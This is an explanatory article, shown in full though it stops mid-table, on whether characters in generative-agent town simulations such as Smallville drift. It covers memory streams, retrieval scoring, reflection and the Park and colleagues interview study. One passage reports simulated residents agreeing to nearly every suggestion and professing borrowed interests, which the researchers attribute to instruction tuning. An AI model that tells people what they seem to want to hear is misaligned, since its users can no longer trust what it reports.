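# Do Characters Stay the Same in Simulated Towns of AI Agents with Memory and Reflection?

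## What is a generative-agent town, and what counts as a change of character?

A generative-agent town is a computer simulation of a community in which a language model writes what every resident says and does. Each resident, called a generative agent, has a name, a short biography and a growing written record of its experiences, which the software consults whenever the resident has to act. Researchers have built such towns since 2023, at first with a couple of dozen residents and later with many thousands. Most of these researchers wanted to know whether the residents would behave in a lifelike way, or whether a crowd of them would reproduce some pattern from human society. Few of the studies set out to test whether a resident is still the same character at the end of a simulation.

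### A resident of Smallville

Smallville is the best known of these towns. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated it with 25 characters and ran it for two simulated days. It looks like an old-fashioned video game seen from above, with small figures walking between houses, a café, a bar, a park, a college dormitory and a few shops.

Before the simulation started, the researchers wrote a one-paragraph seed description of John Lin, one of the characters. He is a shopkeeper at the Willow Market and Pharmacy who loves to help people and keeps looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medicine. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. He thinks Sam Moore next door is a kind man, likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno, and knows of Tamara Taylor and Carmen Ortiz but has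 not met them. The software splits the description at its semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories.

John gets up before the rest of the family, showers, eats breakfast and checks the news at the dining table. Eddy, rushing to get ready for class, tells him about a composition that is due that week and that he is enjoying. After Eddy leaves, Mei asks about him, and John repeats what Eddy told him. By nine John has opened the pharmacy counter. Nobody scripted these events. At each step of the game clock, the model generates a sentence describing what the character is doing, and the game engine turns it into movement on the map. Park and colleagues caution that saying an agent goes somewhere or decides something is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency.

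### Where the character is kept

John's answer to Mei looks like ordinary memory. Yet the model that wrote it had retained nothing of the talk with Eddy.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training, first to predict a huge body of text and then, usually, to favor replies that people rate as helpful and harmless. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that ordinary use does not change the weights after training. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the model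 as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p, returns an answer a and keeps nothing for the next call.

John could tell Mei about the composition because the software had stored the breakfast conversation as text and put it back into the prompt. Anything one might call his personality carries over in the same way. *Position* (2025), which criticizes treating language-model agents like ordinary agents, concludes that a commitment or preference from an earlier exchange has no effect on a later one unless someone reinserts it.

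Lin distinguishes three places where a system built on a language model can hold information: the weights, the prompt, and files outside the model. In Smallville, one model generates every resident's behavior, and its weights don't change during the simulation. A prompt lasts for only one call. Any difference between John and Mei, and any lasting change in John from Wednesday to Thursday, must therefore come from the text stored in files or from how the software selects from it.

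The main file is the memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain language of everything the agent has observed, planned and concluded. It soon outgrows the prompt, so the software retrieves a selection for each call, by recency, importance and relevance, and every so often it has the model write reflections, general conclusions that go into the same list. Most prompts also carry a short summary of who the agent is. Systems differ in how firmly they hold this summary in place:

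- In a classroom exercise that van Duijn and colleagues built on Smallville, the personality description stays constant throughout.
- In Smallville itself the name, age and traits stay constant, but the software regularly has the model rewrite the account of the agent's core characteristics, occupation and feelings about its recent progress from whatever memories it retrieves.
- LangChain, a programming library with its own version of these agents, has one field for permanent traits and another for a self-summary, which it regenerates by default every 3,600 seconds.
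- Some later systems let the agent edit its profile, the current text describing who it is.

A character can therefore change even if no one edits the seed paragraph. The original sentences about John stay in the file, but by the second day it also holds many newer ones, and a search that once returned mostly seed sentences may return mostly recent events. Van Duijn and colleagues warn their students that even a single word in a personality description can fundamentally alter how an agent acts.

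### Four things that can change

"Character" covers several things that can change independently. An agent has stated traits, which are adjectives for its general disposition. Eddy Lin's prompt, for example, describes him as friendly, outgoing and hospitable. An agent also has stated interests and values, such as John's liking for local politics and his attachment to his family. Its manner of speech can be out of character even when the content is right, as when Mei, in Smallville, often greeted her husband with stiff formality. Character also includes conduct, such as whether John opens the counter by nine, whom he seeks out and where he has lunch.

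Suppose that after a week John still introduces himself as a man who loves to help people, but now shuts the pharmacy at noon and sends customers away. A researcher who only interviewed him would miss the change, which would show up in a log of his movements. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), whose agents can edit their own profiles, makes the general point that an agent's self-description, its behavior and the preferences built into its underlying model can differ. The software does not enforce an agent's stated moral boundaries, so a researcher can compare them with what the agent does.

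The seed description is also a much better baseline for some of the four than for others. John's paragraph contains plenty about his affections and his neighbors, but nothing about how he talks and almost nothing about his daily habits. A study of his speech or habits would have to use his first day as the baseline, and by then the model has already filled the gaps with its own defaults.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) defines traits as tendencies that recur across tasks and distinguish one agent from another. Its agents do practical work rather than live in a town, and the traits belong to the models behind them. Still, the paper found separate factors in their logs for how an agent works (planful, deliberate) and how it uses language (talkative, responsible, energetic, absolutist), which gives some support for treating speech and conduct separately. The requirement that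 traits distinguish agents matters more here, because if all 25 residents are equally polite, their politeness belongs to the underlying model and is little evidence of John's character.

Psychologists' standard measure of traits in the narrow sense is the Big Five: openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (order and reliability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood; some questionnaires score its opposite, emotional stability). Researchers can use these scales to set simulated agents' personalities or to measure them. *CitySim* (2025), a simulation of city life, gives each agent a low, medium or high level on every scale, while other researchers have their agents fill in a personality questionnaire.

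The scales leave out much of personality. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* follows the psychologists McAdams and Pals in dividing personality into traits, life stories and "characteristic adaptations", which are roughly the goals, values and habits that a person forms in particular circumstances. John could give up politics for gardening, which would change his adaptations, and still get the same five trait scores.

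### Drift, intended change and ordinary variation

Drift here means a character's movement away from its seed description that the designers did not specify and nobody ordered. The word does not imply blame. An ordered change, for example, is one where a user of Smallville spoke to John as his "inner voice" and told him to run against Sam Moore in the local election. John then decided to run and told his wife and son. *CitySim* has standing rules for such changes. Its agents reconsider their long-term goals every month or after major life events, and the triggers include income below 90% of expenses and a week with fewer than three different social contacts.

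Many cases fall in between. Park and colleagues expected that as memories accumulated "the agent's summary and behavior will evolve", but they did not specify a direction. Ng and colleagues go further by inviting their agents to reconsider who they are, without dictating the outcome. They call the resulting edits identity drift, which seems right, because designers who permit change have not specified what it will be.

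Convergence, in which different characters become more alike, needs a separate check. Suppose John scores 4 and Mei scores 2 on a five-point extraversion questionnaire. If both score 3 a week later, each has drifted by one point and their average is unchanged, but the difference between them is gone. If John instead scores 5 and Mei scores 3, each has also drifted by one point, but they differ as much as before. Measuring only how far each resident has drifted would not distinguish these outcomes, and tracking only the town's average would miss the convergence.

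People's behaviour can vary without their character changing, as when a sociable woman has a silent afternoon. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes traits, which are consistent over time and across relevant situations, from states, which have the same content but last only a short while. In earlier research that the paper cites, differences between people accounted for only 18 to 33 percent of the variance in Big Five states, and the rest came from the same person varying from one moment to another. Extraversion varies most and agreeableness comparatively little. One influential account, whole trait theory, accordingly treats a trait as the whole distribution of someone's states. On that view, a change of character is a shift in the distribution, and a single unusual state is weak evidence of one.

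Bauditz and colleagues also distinguish the situations people encounter from how people interpret them. If John says little all day at an empty counter, he may have had nobody to talk to. In one study, they held the situation roughly constant by placing 189 participants in standardized group conversations. A researcher could do the same in a simulated town by giving John the same scene or question several times at the start and several times at the end. The repetition is needed because the software usually draws at random from the model's probabilities, so an identical prompt can produce different replies.

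### How much consistency to want

In Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville study, describes two groups that could use generative agents. Game designers want characters that remember every interaction with the player instead of repeating the same few lines. Social scientists hope to test interventions, such as a measure against disinformation in an online forum, on a simulated population first.

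A game obviously suffers if its surly innkeeper has turned charming by the third evening. The harm to social science research is harder to see. Suppose a researcher tests a warning label on a simulated forum of stubborn and credulous characters, and they all grow reasonable within a simulated week because the underlying model tends to make characters reasonable. The label would appear to work. Lifelike behavior doesn't prevent this problem. Park and colleagues asked human judges to rank believability, but a character can be believable without being consistent. Each of the newly reasonable forum members might be entirely convincing to someone who had not met them before.

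But a John who never changed would be a poor imitation of a person. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compares 887 Americans' beliefs about change over a lifetime with data from eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people. The Americans rated the Big Five traits as changing less than nearly everything else they were asked about. In the surveys, average trait levels changed about as much as life satisfaction, subjective health, income and self-esteem, and often more.

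Those changes happen over decades, though, and the evidence that single events change personality is much weaker. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, call the effects in earlier work "unsystematic, tenuous, and difficult to replicate". They followed 623 people across three assessments two years apart and found several effects, which depended on the person's age and gender, how they saw the event, and how the researchers measured personality. By human standards, then, it would be suspect if a resident's extraversion rose sharply after one good party, or if his opinion of a neighbor stayed exactly the same after a bitter quarrel. Over a few simulated days, we would expect knowledge, plans and friendships to change quickly and traits hardly at all.

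### The main simulations, 2023 to 2026

Park and colleagues posted a draft of the Smallville paper in April 2023 and presented the work that autumn. Simulations with much larger populations followed. Van Duijn and colleagues date two of the best-known, Project Sid and OASIS, to 2024. Project Sid was aimed at an "AI civilization", and OASIS models social media with up to a million agents. AgentSociety, another large-scale simulation, came out in early 2025, and *CitySim*, which simulates a city in five-minute steps, came out that June.

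Two more simulations appeared in August 2026. *MicroVerse* has 25 agents, as Smallville did, but puts them on a bare grid where access to water decides who survives. It studies how the agents rewrite their own profiles. *CityReal* simulates a city, and at the end of each simulated day its software prompts the model to condense every resident's experiences into statements about that resident's recurring tendencies. It adds at most three new statements a day and keeps no more than a hundred.

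## How do memory and reflection carry a character from day to day?

Smallville's software also condenses its residents' experiences into conclusions roughly two or three times per simulated day. Retrieved memories and conclusions shape an agent's plans and speech, and the software records what the agent does next. Park and colleagues designed this cycle to keep behavior coherent over time. It also determines which facts about John Lin reach the model on a given morning.

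### What the software records

At every time step, the game server sends each agent information about the people and objects within a preset visual range, and the software stores it as short sentences. Isabella Rodriguez, who owns Hobbs Cafe, might accumulate one sentence about setting out the pastries, another about Maria Lopez studying for a chemistry test over coffee, and a third about an empty refrigerator. Each record also includes when it was created and when it was last retrieved.

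John's seed paragraph supplies his first ten records. Only one, about his work and his wish to help people, is mainly about John himself. The others are about his family, neighbors and colleagues. Park and colleagues describe no mechanism that treats these ten differently from later records, so from the first morning, sentences about shelves and refrigerators can take their place in the prompt.

### How it selects memories

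Park and colleagues thought that putting the whole memory stream into the prompt would have distracted the model, gpt-3.5-turbo, even if it had fit. They give the example of asking Isabella what she is passionate about these days. When the model worked from a summary of all her experiences, she talked about collaborating on events and keeping a cafe clean and organized. When it worked from selected memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning occasions such as the Valentine's Day party. Isabella comes across as a different person in the two answers, although both draw on the same record.

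To make the selection, the software computes three numbers for every record. Recency depends on how long ago the software last retrieved the record:

recency = 0.995^h

Here h is the number of game hours since that retrieval. A record takes about 138 hours, nearly six days, to lose half its recency.

The model rates each record's importance from 1 to 10 once, when the software creates the record. The prompt puts brushing one's teeth at the bottom of the scale and a breakup or a college acceptance at the top. The model gave cleaning up a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. This scale favors dramatic events over typical ones. John's opening the pharmacy counter at nine would presumably rate near the bottom, though his neighbors would probably consider it part of his character.

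Relevance measures how closely the record's meaning matches a query, a sentence describing the current situation or question. The software converts both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The relevance score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

These three numbers have different ranges, so the software stretches each of them to run from 0 to 1 across the stored memories and then adds them up:

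scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

score = scaled recency + scaled importance + scaled relevance

The general formula allows a different weight for each term, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The highest-scoring records go into the prompt until it is full. Mesa-LLM, a programming library with a similar memory, includes a scaling function that mirrors the one in the code Park and colleagues released (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*). If all records have the same value, the function gives each the midpoint, 0.5.

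### A seed fact against a fresh conversation

Suppose that after two days the software looks up "John Lin's core characteristics" and the stream holds only three records. The importance ratings and similarities below are invented, but the recency values follow from the formula.

| Record | Hours since last retrieval | Recency before scaling | Importance | Similarity to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
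| John loves to help people (seed) | 48 | 0.79 | 6 | 0.80 |
| John and Sam Moore are discussing a community garden | 0 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.65 |
| The pharmacy shelf is tidy | 24 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.40 |

After scaling, the scores are:

| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves to help people (seed) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| John and Sam Moore are discussing a community garden | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 2.43 |
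| The pharmacy shelf is tidy | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The garden conversation ranks first, even though the query was about John's character and the seed fact is more important and more relevant. The two memories differed in recency by only 0.21 before scaling, but by 1 after it. If the software had added the unscaled recency values instead, the seed fact would have ranked first, with a score of 2.79 against 2.43 for the garden conversation.

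Scaling stretches the recency scores as far after one hour as after 48. After one hour, the oldest record has a recency of 0.995 and the newest has 1, and scaling turns these into 0 and 1. Seed facts are the oldest records in the stream, so any that the software has never retrieved keep a scaled recency of zero. To outrank a record retrieved a moment ago, such a fact must lead by more than one point out of a possible two on importance and relevance combined. The rate of decay hardly matters. With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.995, the seed fact and the conversation would keep their scaled values of 0 and 1, and the tidy shelf record would move from 0.47 to 0.44.

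One retrieval is enough to move the seed fact to the top of the ranking, because it resets the fact's recency. If the software had last looked it up two hours ago, its recency before scaling would be 0.99, the shelf would now be the stalest record, and the seed fact would have the highest score by a wide margin, at 2.91. Facts that come up regularly therefore stay near the top. John's friendship with Tom Moreno, for example, gets a fresh timestamp whenever a meeting with Tom leads the software to look up their relationship. A neglected fact, such as John's liking for local politics, may stay at the bottom until someone mentions the election.

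Which of a resident's memories count as recent depends partly on the software's own routines. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) found a similar problem in a memory system for coding agents, which write and repair software. That system updated a record's timestamp whenever it automatically included the record in a prompt, so a recent timestamp did not show that the agent had needed the record. Smallville updates the timestamp only when it retrieves a memory, but it runs some searches on a schedule, and those searches presumably update the timestamp of every memory they return.

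The order would make little difference for three records, which would all fit into one prompt, but it matters in a stream of several hundred, where most records are left out. *Large Language Model Assisted Experiment Design with Generative Human-Behavior Agents* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which ran economic experiments on Smallville's residents, describes the search as covering a given time window. A window shorter than the simulation would exclude seed facts that had not been retrieved, whatever their scores.

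### How events become conclusions

Park and colleagues use Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, to show why agents need more than a log of events. A user asks Klaus which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations, the model picks Wolfgang, the dorm neighbor Klaus runs into most often, though the two only see each other in passing. When Klaus's memory also includes reflections, the model picks Maria Lopez, who shares Klaus's interest in research.

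The software produces reflections as follows:

1. It adds up the importance ratings of the latest events that the agent has perceived. When the sum passes 150, it starts a round of reflection.
2. It gives the model the agent's 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that they could answer. For Klaus, one was what topic he is passionate about.
3. It uses each question as a query and retrieves matching memories, which can include earlier reflections.
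4. It numbers the retrieved statements and asks the model for five high-level insights, each with the numbers of the statements that support it.
5. It stores each insight as a new memory, with pointers to the cited records.

A typical result is that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15".

The reflection threshold gives a rough estimate of how quickly the seed facts become a minority. Park and colleagues don't report the average importance rating, but if it is 2, a reflection occurs after about 75 events, and two or three reflections a day imply 150 to 225 events. John's ten seed records would then make up about a twentieth of his stream by the first night. They could be among the 100 latest records at the first reflection, but probably not at later ones. After that, the model generates its questions about John from recent events, and his seed facts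 are used only if the search for evidence finds them.

Reflections also turn records of events into claims about a character's state of mind, or about something close to a trait. One of Klaus's observations is that he is reading a book on gentrification. In the list of numbered statements, this has become an earlier reflection that he *enjoys* reading such a book, and the model cites that reflection as evidence of his dedication. The observation establishes only that he was reading. Klaus may well be devoted to research, since he spends hours on his paper, but the method would work the same way for a student who was reading reluctantly. The pointers let a researcher trace a conclusion back to its sources, but Park and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the sources support it, or that withdraws it later if the agent loses interest.

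Park and colleagues call the result a tree, with observations as its leaves and increasingly abstract statements above them. Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, call the step from 100 records to three questions "extreme summarization" and interpret most of the architecture as some kind of summary. On this reading, information about each resident is summarized several times, and some of it is lost each time.

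Reflection can preserve a character as well. If John helps customers all day, the model will probably conclude that he is devoted to them, which restates part of his seed description in a new record. After a few days the original sentence may rank too low to appear in the prompt, but newer records still contain its meaning. Reflection doesn't restate qualities that John has no occasion to show.

### The description in the prompt

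A conclusion usually has to get into John's summary description before it can affect much of what he does. Only the name, age and traits in that description are fixed. Park and colleagues explain in an appendix that the software rebuilds the rest by running three searches, which for Eddy Lin are "Eddy Lin's core characteristics", "Eddy Lin's current daily occupation" and "Eddy Lin's feeling about his recent progress in life". The model summarizes the results of each search, and the software adds the three summaries to the fixed part. The software then stores the resulting description and reuses it until the next scheduled rebuild.

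The fixed part of Eddy's description is short. Its three trait adjectives are the most secure part of his character, because no experience can remove them. They also make his personality harder to measure. If a researcher gave Eddy a personality questionnaire with this description in the prompt, the word "outgoing" would be there when the model answered the questions on extraversion, so a steady score might show only that the prompt still contained the word.

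Everything more specific about Eddy depends on the searches. His love of exploring musical styles stays in the paragraph as long as the software retrieves memories that mention it and the model includes it. His plans and conversations draw on the same paragraph between rebuilds, which keeps him consistent. But if a rebuild introduces a mistake, it affects all of them until the next rebuild.

Liu and colleagues describe a somewhat different arrangement in their run of Smallville, where each resident's background has three parts. "Innate" holds personality traits, such as being friendly and outgoing. "Learned" holds what Liu and colleagues call permanent characteristics, such as that Isabella owns Hobbs Cafe and loves to make people feel welcome. "Currently" holds the resident's recent goal, which for Isabella at the start is to throw a Valentine's Day party. The constant description in van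 Duijn and colleagues' classroom version also includes learned traits.

The difference matters for drift. If "Learned" is permanent, the model always receives Isabella's wish to make people feel welcome, no matter how much else happens to her. Under the procedure in the appendix, the system has to find and summarize that wish again at each rebuild. Two research teams could therefore both report using the Smallville architecture but protect quite different amounts of a character. "Currently" will go out of date either way, because on February 15 Isabella can no longer be planning a party for February 14.

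Liu and colleagues steered Isabella and Klaus by changing only the "Currently" field in their backgrounds. They added a sentence to each saying that Isabella had to propose how to divide $1,000 between the two, and left "Innate" and "Learned" as they were. The change redirected the characters' plans, and they discussed the money when they met.

### From description to conduct

Each morning the software prompts the model for a rough plan of the agent's day, giving it the agent's summary description and a summary of the previous day. The model divides the day into five to eight parts, then into hours, and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes, adding the detail shortly before the agent needs it. Without a plan, the model chooses what the agent does at each moment separately. Park and colleagues found that Klaus would then eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one.

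In the paper's example, Eddy's summary description includes a sentence, which the model wrote from retrieved memories, saying that he wants to spend more hours a day on his composition. His plan therefore sets aside one to five in the afternoon for that work.

The summary of the previous day helps keep a character's routine stable, since a model that is shown what Eddy did on Tuesday is likely to write something similar for Wednesday. Eddy finished his Tuesday morning routine at seven and got ready for bed around ten, while his Wednesday plan has him getting up at eight and going to bed by eleven. An hour's difference on one day is ordinary variation, but Thursday's plan will start from Wednesday's times, and nothing in the planning prompt refers back to his original hours, so small changes could add up. Park and colleagues do not explain how the software writes the summary. Feng and colleagues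 assume that it searches for the agent's plan from that day, in which case Thursday's routine would follow what Eddy intended to do on Wednesday more than what he did.

At each step, the software checks whether the agent should react to something. On the afternoon of February 13, John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The software looks up John's relationship with Eddy and what he knows about Eddy's walks. The model summarizes the results and suggests that John might ask about Eddy's composition. The software then rewrites the rest of John's plan and generates the conversation line by line, searching each speaker's memories of the other. Eddy's side of the exchange includes a statement that his father is caring and interested in his schoolwork. So part of John's character is stored in other residents' memories and influences how they talk to him.

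### One trip around the loop

Suppose John and Sam return to the community garden several times. The software records each conversation, and at the next reflection one of the three questions is what John cares about outside work. The model concludes that he is interested in gardening. When the software next searches for John's core characteristics, this general statement about his interests matches the query better than the record of a chat, so gardening enters his summary description. The next morning's plan includes an hour of gardening. John goes to the garden, and the software records him digging, which counts as evidence at the following reflection.

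If John brought up the garden because he had always wanted one, the loop resembles how people develop hobbies. But even if he only went along with Sam out of politeness, the stream records that he discussed a garden, and the loop processes that memory no differently. Park and colleagues report that Isabella's interests shifted toward those of her neighbors in roughly this way. In MicroVerse, agents can skip most of the loop and edit their profiles directly.

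The same loop keeps John's character stable at the pharmacy. He helps customers, the model concludes that he is helpful, his description includes that conclusion, and he returns to the counter as planned. His job gives him evidence of his helpfulness every day. Whether the loop preserves a quality or replaces it depends largely on what the agent's days are like.

Klaus's interviews suggest how other people's concerns can enter a character's self-description. Asked about his interests after two simulated days, he named writing, research and the effects of gentrification, which fits a sociology student. Asked what inspired him most, he mentioned local politics, "medication development", mathematical patterns in nature, Abigail's art project and Jennifer Moore's passion for art. Easier access to medication was John's concern in his seed description. Klaus had the same stored memories for both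 answers, so they probably differ largely because each question retrieved different memories, although the model's random choice of words could also play a part. Park and colleagues published these answers as samples, without a matching interview from the first morning, so the answers can't show how much Klaus had changed.

Liu and colleagues compared the same character at two times of day. They had Isabella play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. She divided $1,000 with Klaus, and separately with "Alice Brown", who does not exist in Smallville. They ran 30 copies of the experiment at 8 a.m., before the residents had any memories of one another, and again at 10 p.m. The memory stream did not record the games, so the morning game could not influence the evening one.

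In the morning, Isabella kept similar amounts whether she played with Alice or Klaus. By the evening, she kept about half with Alice and about 62 percent with Klaus, with whom she had been planning the party. The model's stated reason for one 600–400 split was that Isabella deserved more because she had led the planning and the discussions. In experiments with humans, by contrast, people tend to give more to those they are close to. Isabella's choices also varied less in the evening. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the summaries of her memories, which were full of phrases such as "appear to" in the morning and later became more definite.

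This is good evidence that a day of memories can change an agent's behavior while the model and the question stay the same. It is much weaker evidence about Isabella's character, because the prompt that Liu and colleagues print summarizes her relationship with the other player but doesn't describe her traits. They measured how Isabella's memories of Klaus affected her treatment of him. She split the money evenly with a stranger, so there is no sign that she had become greedier in general.

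### How much the wording and the weights matter

Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a small change in how the software weighs memories can alter an agent as much as a change in its personality description. They have their students test this in a cafe with three agents. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with matching personalities, and Bernard is their moody and sometimes confrontational manager. Maeve has the standard memory. Dolores's retrieval score has a fourth term for a memory's emotional charge, scaled from 0 to 1 and multiplied by 1.5 if the memory is unpleasant. If Bernard criticizes Dolores and later praises her equally strongly, the criticism can score up to half a point higher than the praise when the two memories match in every other respect.

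The design is based on psychological findings that people remember insults longer than compliments. Unpleasant memories should also make Dolores reflect more often, because the software rates them as more important and these ratings count toward the threshold of 150 that triggers reflection. She could end up with a darker view of Bernard, and of herself, than Maeve forms from the same treatment. The textbook presents this as an exercise and reports no results, so the warning is plausible, but the textbook provides no evidence of how far such agents diverge.

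Retrieval weights can change which of John's memories reach the model. *Measure Before You Manage* adapts Park and colleagues' score for its coding agents, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance. In the worked example, these weights give the seed fact, John's wish to help people, 5.0 points and the garden conversation 3.98, which reverses their order. Recency can supply a third of the maximum score with equal weights, but only an eleventh with the adapted ones. Such weights should make a character more resistant to passing events, but slower to take in something that has just happened.

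The Mesa-LLM library keeps at most 200 memory entries by default and drops the oldest to make room. It ranks the rest by recency and importance alone, because its programmers have not yet added relevance. If a designer stored a resident's seed description only in this list, the library would eventually delete it. Even before then, a search for the resident's core traits would return whatever was recent or rated important, because without relevance the wording of the query does not affect the ranking.

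## Did the Smallville characters stay consistent over two days?

After two simulated days, the Smallville residents whose interviews Park and colleagues published could still introduce themselves in ways that fit their original roles, though some also professed interests they seem to have picked up from their neighbors. These observations come from two studies with other aims. In one, human judges ranked how believable the residents' interview answers were. In the other, the researchers let the town run and watched whether news spread, friendships formed and guests turned up at a party. Neither study compared a resident's character on the first morning with that resident's character at the end.

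### The interview study

Park and colleagues interviewed residents at the end of a two-day run, asking 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises, and reflections. The self-knowledge questions come closest to a test of character. The researchers asked residents to introduce themselves and describe their occupation, an interest, the people they live with, and a typical weekday. Park and colleagues say these questions probe "coherence and consistency" in the residents' character.

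The software produced four answers to each question, using all, some or none of the resident's stored memories. For a human baseline, the researchers hired a different online worker for each of the 25 residents. Each worker watched a replay of the resident's two days, read the memory stream and answered in the resident's voice. The first author checked one answer from each worker and had other workers redo four workers' sets of answers.

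Each of 100 judges then watched a replay of one resident's life and could read that resident's memory stream. The judge saw one question from each of the five groups, with the answers from all five conditions, and ranked the conditions from most to least believable.

| Condition | What the answers could draw on | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
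| No reflection | Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | Observations | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | A person's reading of the replay and the memories | 22.95 |
| No memory | Nothing from the memory stream | 21.21 |

TrueSkill is a rating system for games with several players, which Xbox Live has used to rank people. Here it treats each judge's ranking as the result of a five-player match. A condition gains points by finishing above others, and gains most by finishing above a condition with a higher rating. Only the gaps between ratings carry meaning. With the system's standard settings, the chance that condition A finishes above condition B is roughly

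P(A above B) = Φ((rating of A − rating of B) / 6)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Park and colleagues kept those settings, the full system would beat the version without reflection about 69 percent of the time and the version without memory about 93 percent of the time. They also describe the second gap as eight standard deviations, which sounds enormous. But the standard deviation in question, about 0.7 points, expresses how uncertain TrueSkill is about a rating. It shrinks as more judges take part, so it isn't a measure of how much the answers varied.

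The crowdworkers did little better than the version with no memory, and a separate test on the ranks found no significant difference between the two. Park and colleagues say they included the workers to check for basic competence, not to represent the best that people can do, and a novelist who had invented Klaus would be a harder comparison.

The published ratings combine all five groups of questions and give no separate score for self-knowledge. The full system may therefore have scored highest mainly because it remembered facts such as who was running for mayor.

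### Why a changed character could still score well

The judges compared each answer with the resident's life so far, including any drift that had already happened. Suppose Isabella spends two days agreeing to other people's ideas about Shakespeare and then tells an interviewer that she loves literature. A judge who has watched the replay will probably, and reasonably, find that believable. An answer that was closer to her seed description but didn't fit those conversations might rank lower.

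In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), three evaluators rated agents in an eight-resident town from 0 to 5 on several criteria. One version scored 4.83 for consistency of persona, 4.48 for credibility and only 2.80 for diversity of behavior. Three evaluators is a small sample, but the scores illustrate that a character can be very consistent and also rather repetitive.

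Another limit of the comparison between versions is that all four software conditions used memories from the same run of the full system. The agents tested "without reflection" had used reflection throughout the two days and lost access to the resulting conclusions only for the interview. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. They expect it to understate the benefit of their architecture, since an agent that had gone without reflection from the start would have behaved differently, and presumably less believably.

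That may be right about believability, but there is no similar reason to expect that removing reflection would make characters drift more, or less. Without reflection, John might lose the repeated conclusion that he is helpful, but he might also never conclude that he loves gardening. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* cites the Smallville study for the claim that agents without retrieval and reflection "lose coherence within hours of simulated time". However, no resident in the interview study ran without them for even one simulated hour. The closest support is the example of Klaus eating lunch three times, which concerns an agent without a plan.

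### Self-introductions at the end of the run

Abigail Chen, an animator, said she was 25, loved creative projects, worked on art and animation, and looked for ways to combine art with technology. Klaus said he was a 20-year-old sociology student at Oak Hill College who cared about social justice and was writing about gentrification in low-income communities. He described a typical weekday of work in the library, with breaks for lunch at Hobbs Cafe and a walk in the park. These stops are almost the same as those in a plan that Park and colleagues print elsewhere in the paper.

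Rajiv Patel, a painter, stayed in character when he said he was too busy with an upcoming show to plan on attending the Valentine's Day party. Six other residents were invited but did not come. Four of the seven said they were interested when the researchers asked, but they had not planned to go. An interviewer relying only on their answers would have expected them to attend.

These introductions are reasonable evidence that the residents kept their basic identities. They were not a very demanding test, because the software keeps each resident's name, age and trait adjectives in the prompt, and a student's activities over two days of college life often remind him of his role. The introductions also come from a small published sample that Park and colleagues picked as illustrations.

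The researchers asked every resident, at both the start and the end, whether they knew each of the others, and counted a pair as acquainted if both said yes. The share of acquainted pairs rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to about 222, so residents had many more people to be influenced by at the end. Asking the five self-knowledge questions at both points too would have given a baseline for character.

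### Isabella's interest in literature

Park and colleagues conclude that other residents' interests shaped Isabella's over time. Residents suggested additions to her party, including a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. The suggestions did not fit her interests or characteristics, but she rarely said no. When someone later asked whether she liked English literature, she replied that she was "very interested in literature" and had been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community. Park and colleagues suspect that training the model to follow instructions made the residents too cooperative.

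Nothing known of Isabella's starting description mentions literature, so a real taste for it would count as drift.

The question "Do you like English literature?" invites a yes, and a model that has Isabella accept nearly every suggestion would probably have her say yes to this too. She might have given the same answer on the first morning, before anyone had mentioned Shakespeare. A researcher could check by asking a fresh copy of Isabella the question several times, and by asking the two-day-old Isabella about something nobody had raised with her, such as astronomy. If she were equally keen on astronomy, her answer about literature would reflect her tendency to agree. If only the older Isabella said yes, and only to literature, her memories would be the likely cause.

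The evidence for Isabella's new taste for literature is a single answer. Park and colleagues do not report that she ever picked up a book or added a reading to the party's program. They describe well how she accepted other people's plans, but they do not count how often she agreed.

### Klaus and his neighbors' interests

Klaus's answer about what inspired him most is the other likely case of borrowed interests. He lists his own research and creative writing first, but the rest of the list sounds like other people's interests.

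His seed description would help show whether he acquired these interests in the simulation, but the paper prints only John's in full. *Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) supplies part of the missing information by listing who knew whom on the first morning of a re-run of the town. The list is not an exact record of the 2023 starting point, since it links about 90 pairs and the original opening interviews found about 50. But because it includes more pairs, a pair's absence from it is some evidence that the two didn't know each other at the start of the original run.

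| What Klaus named | Closest match in the town | Klaus's link to that person at the start |
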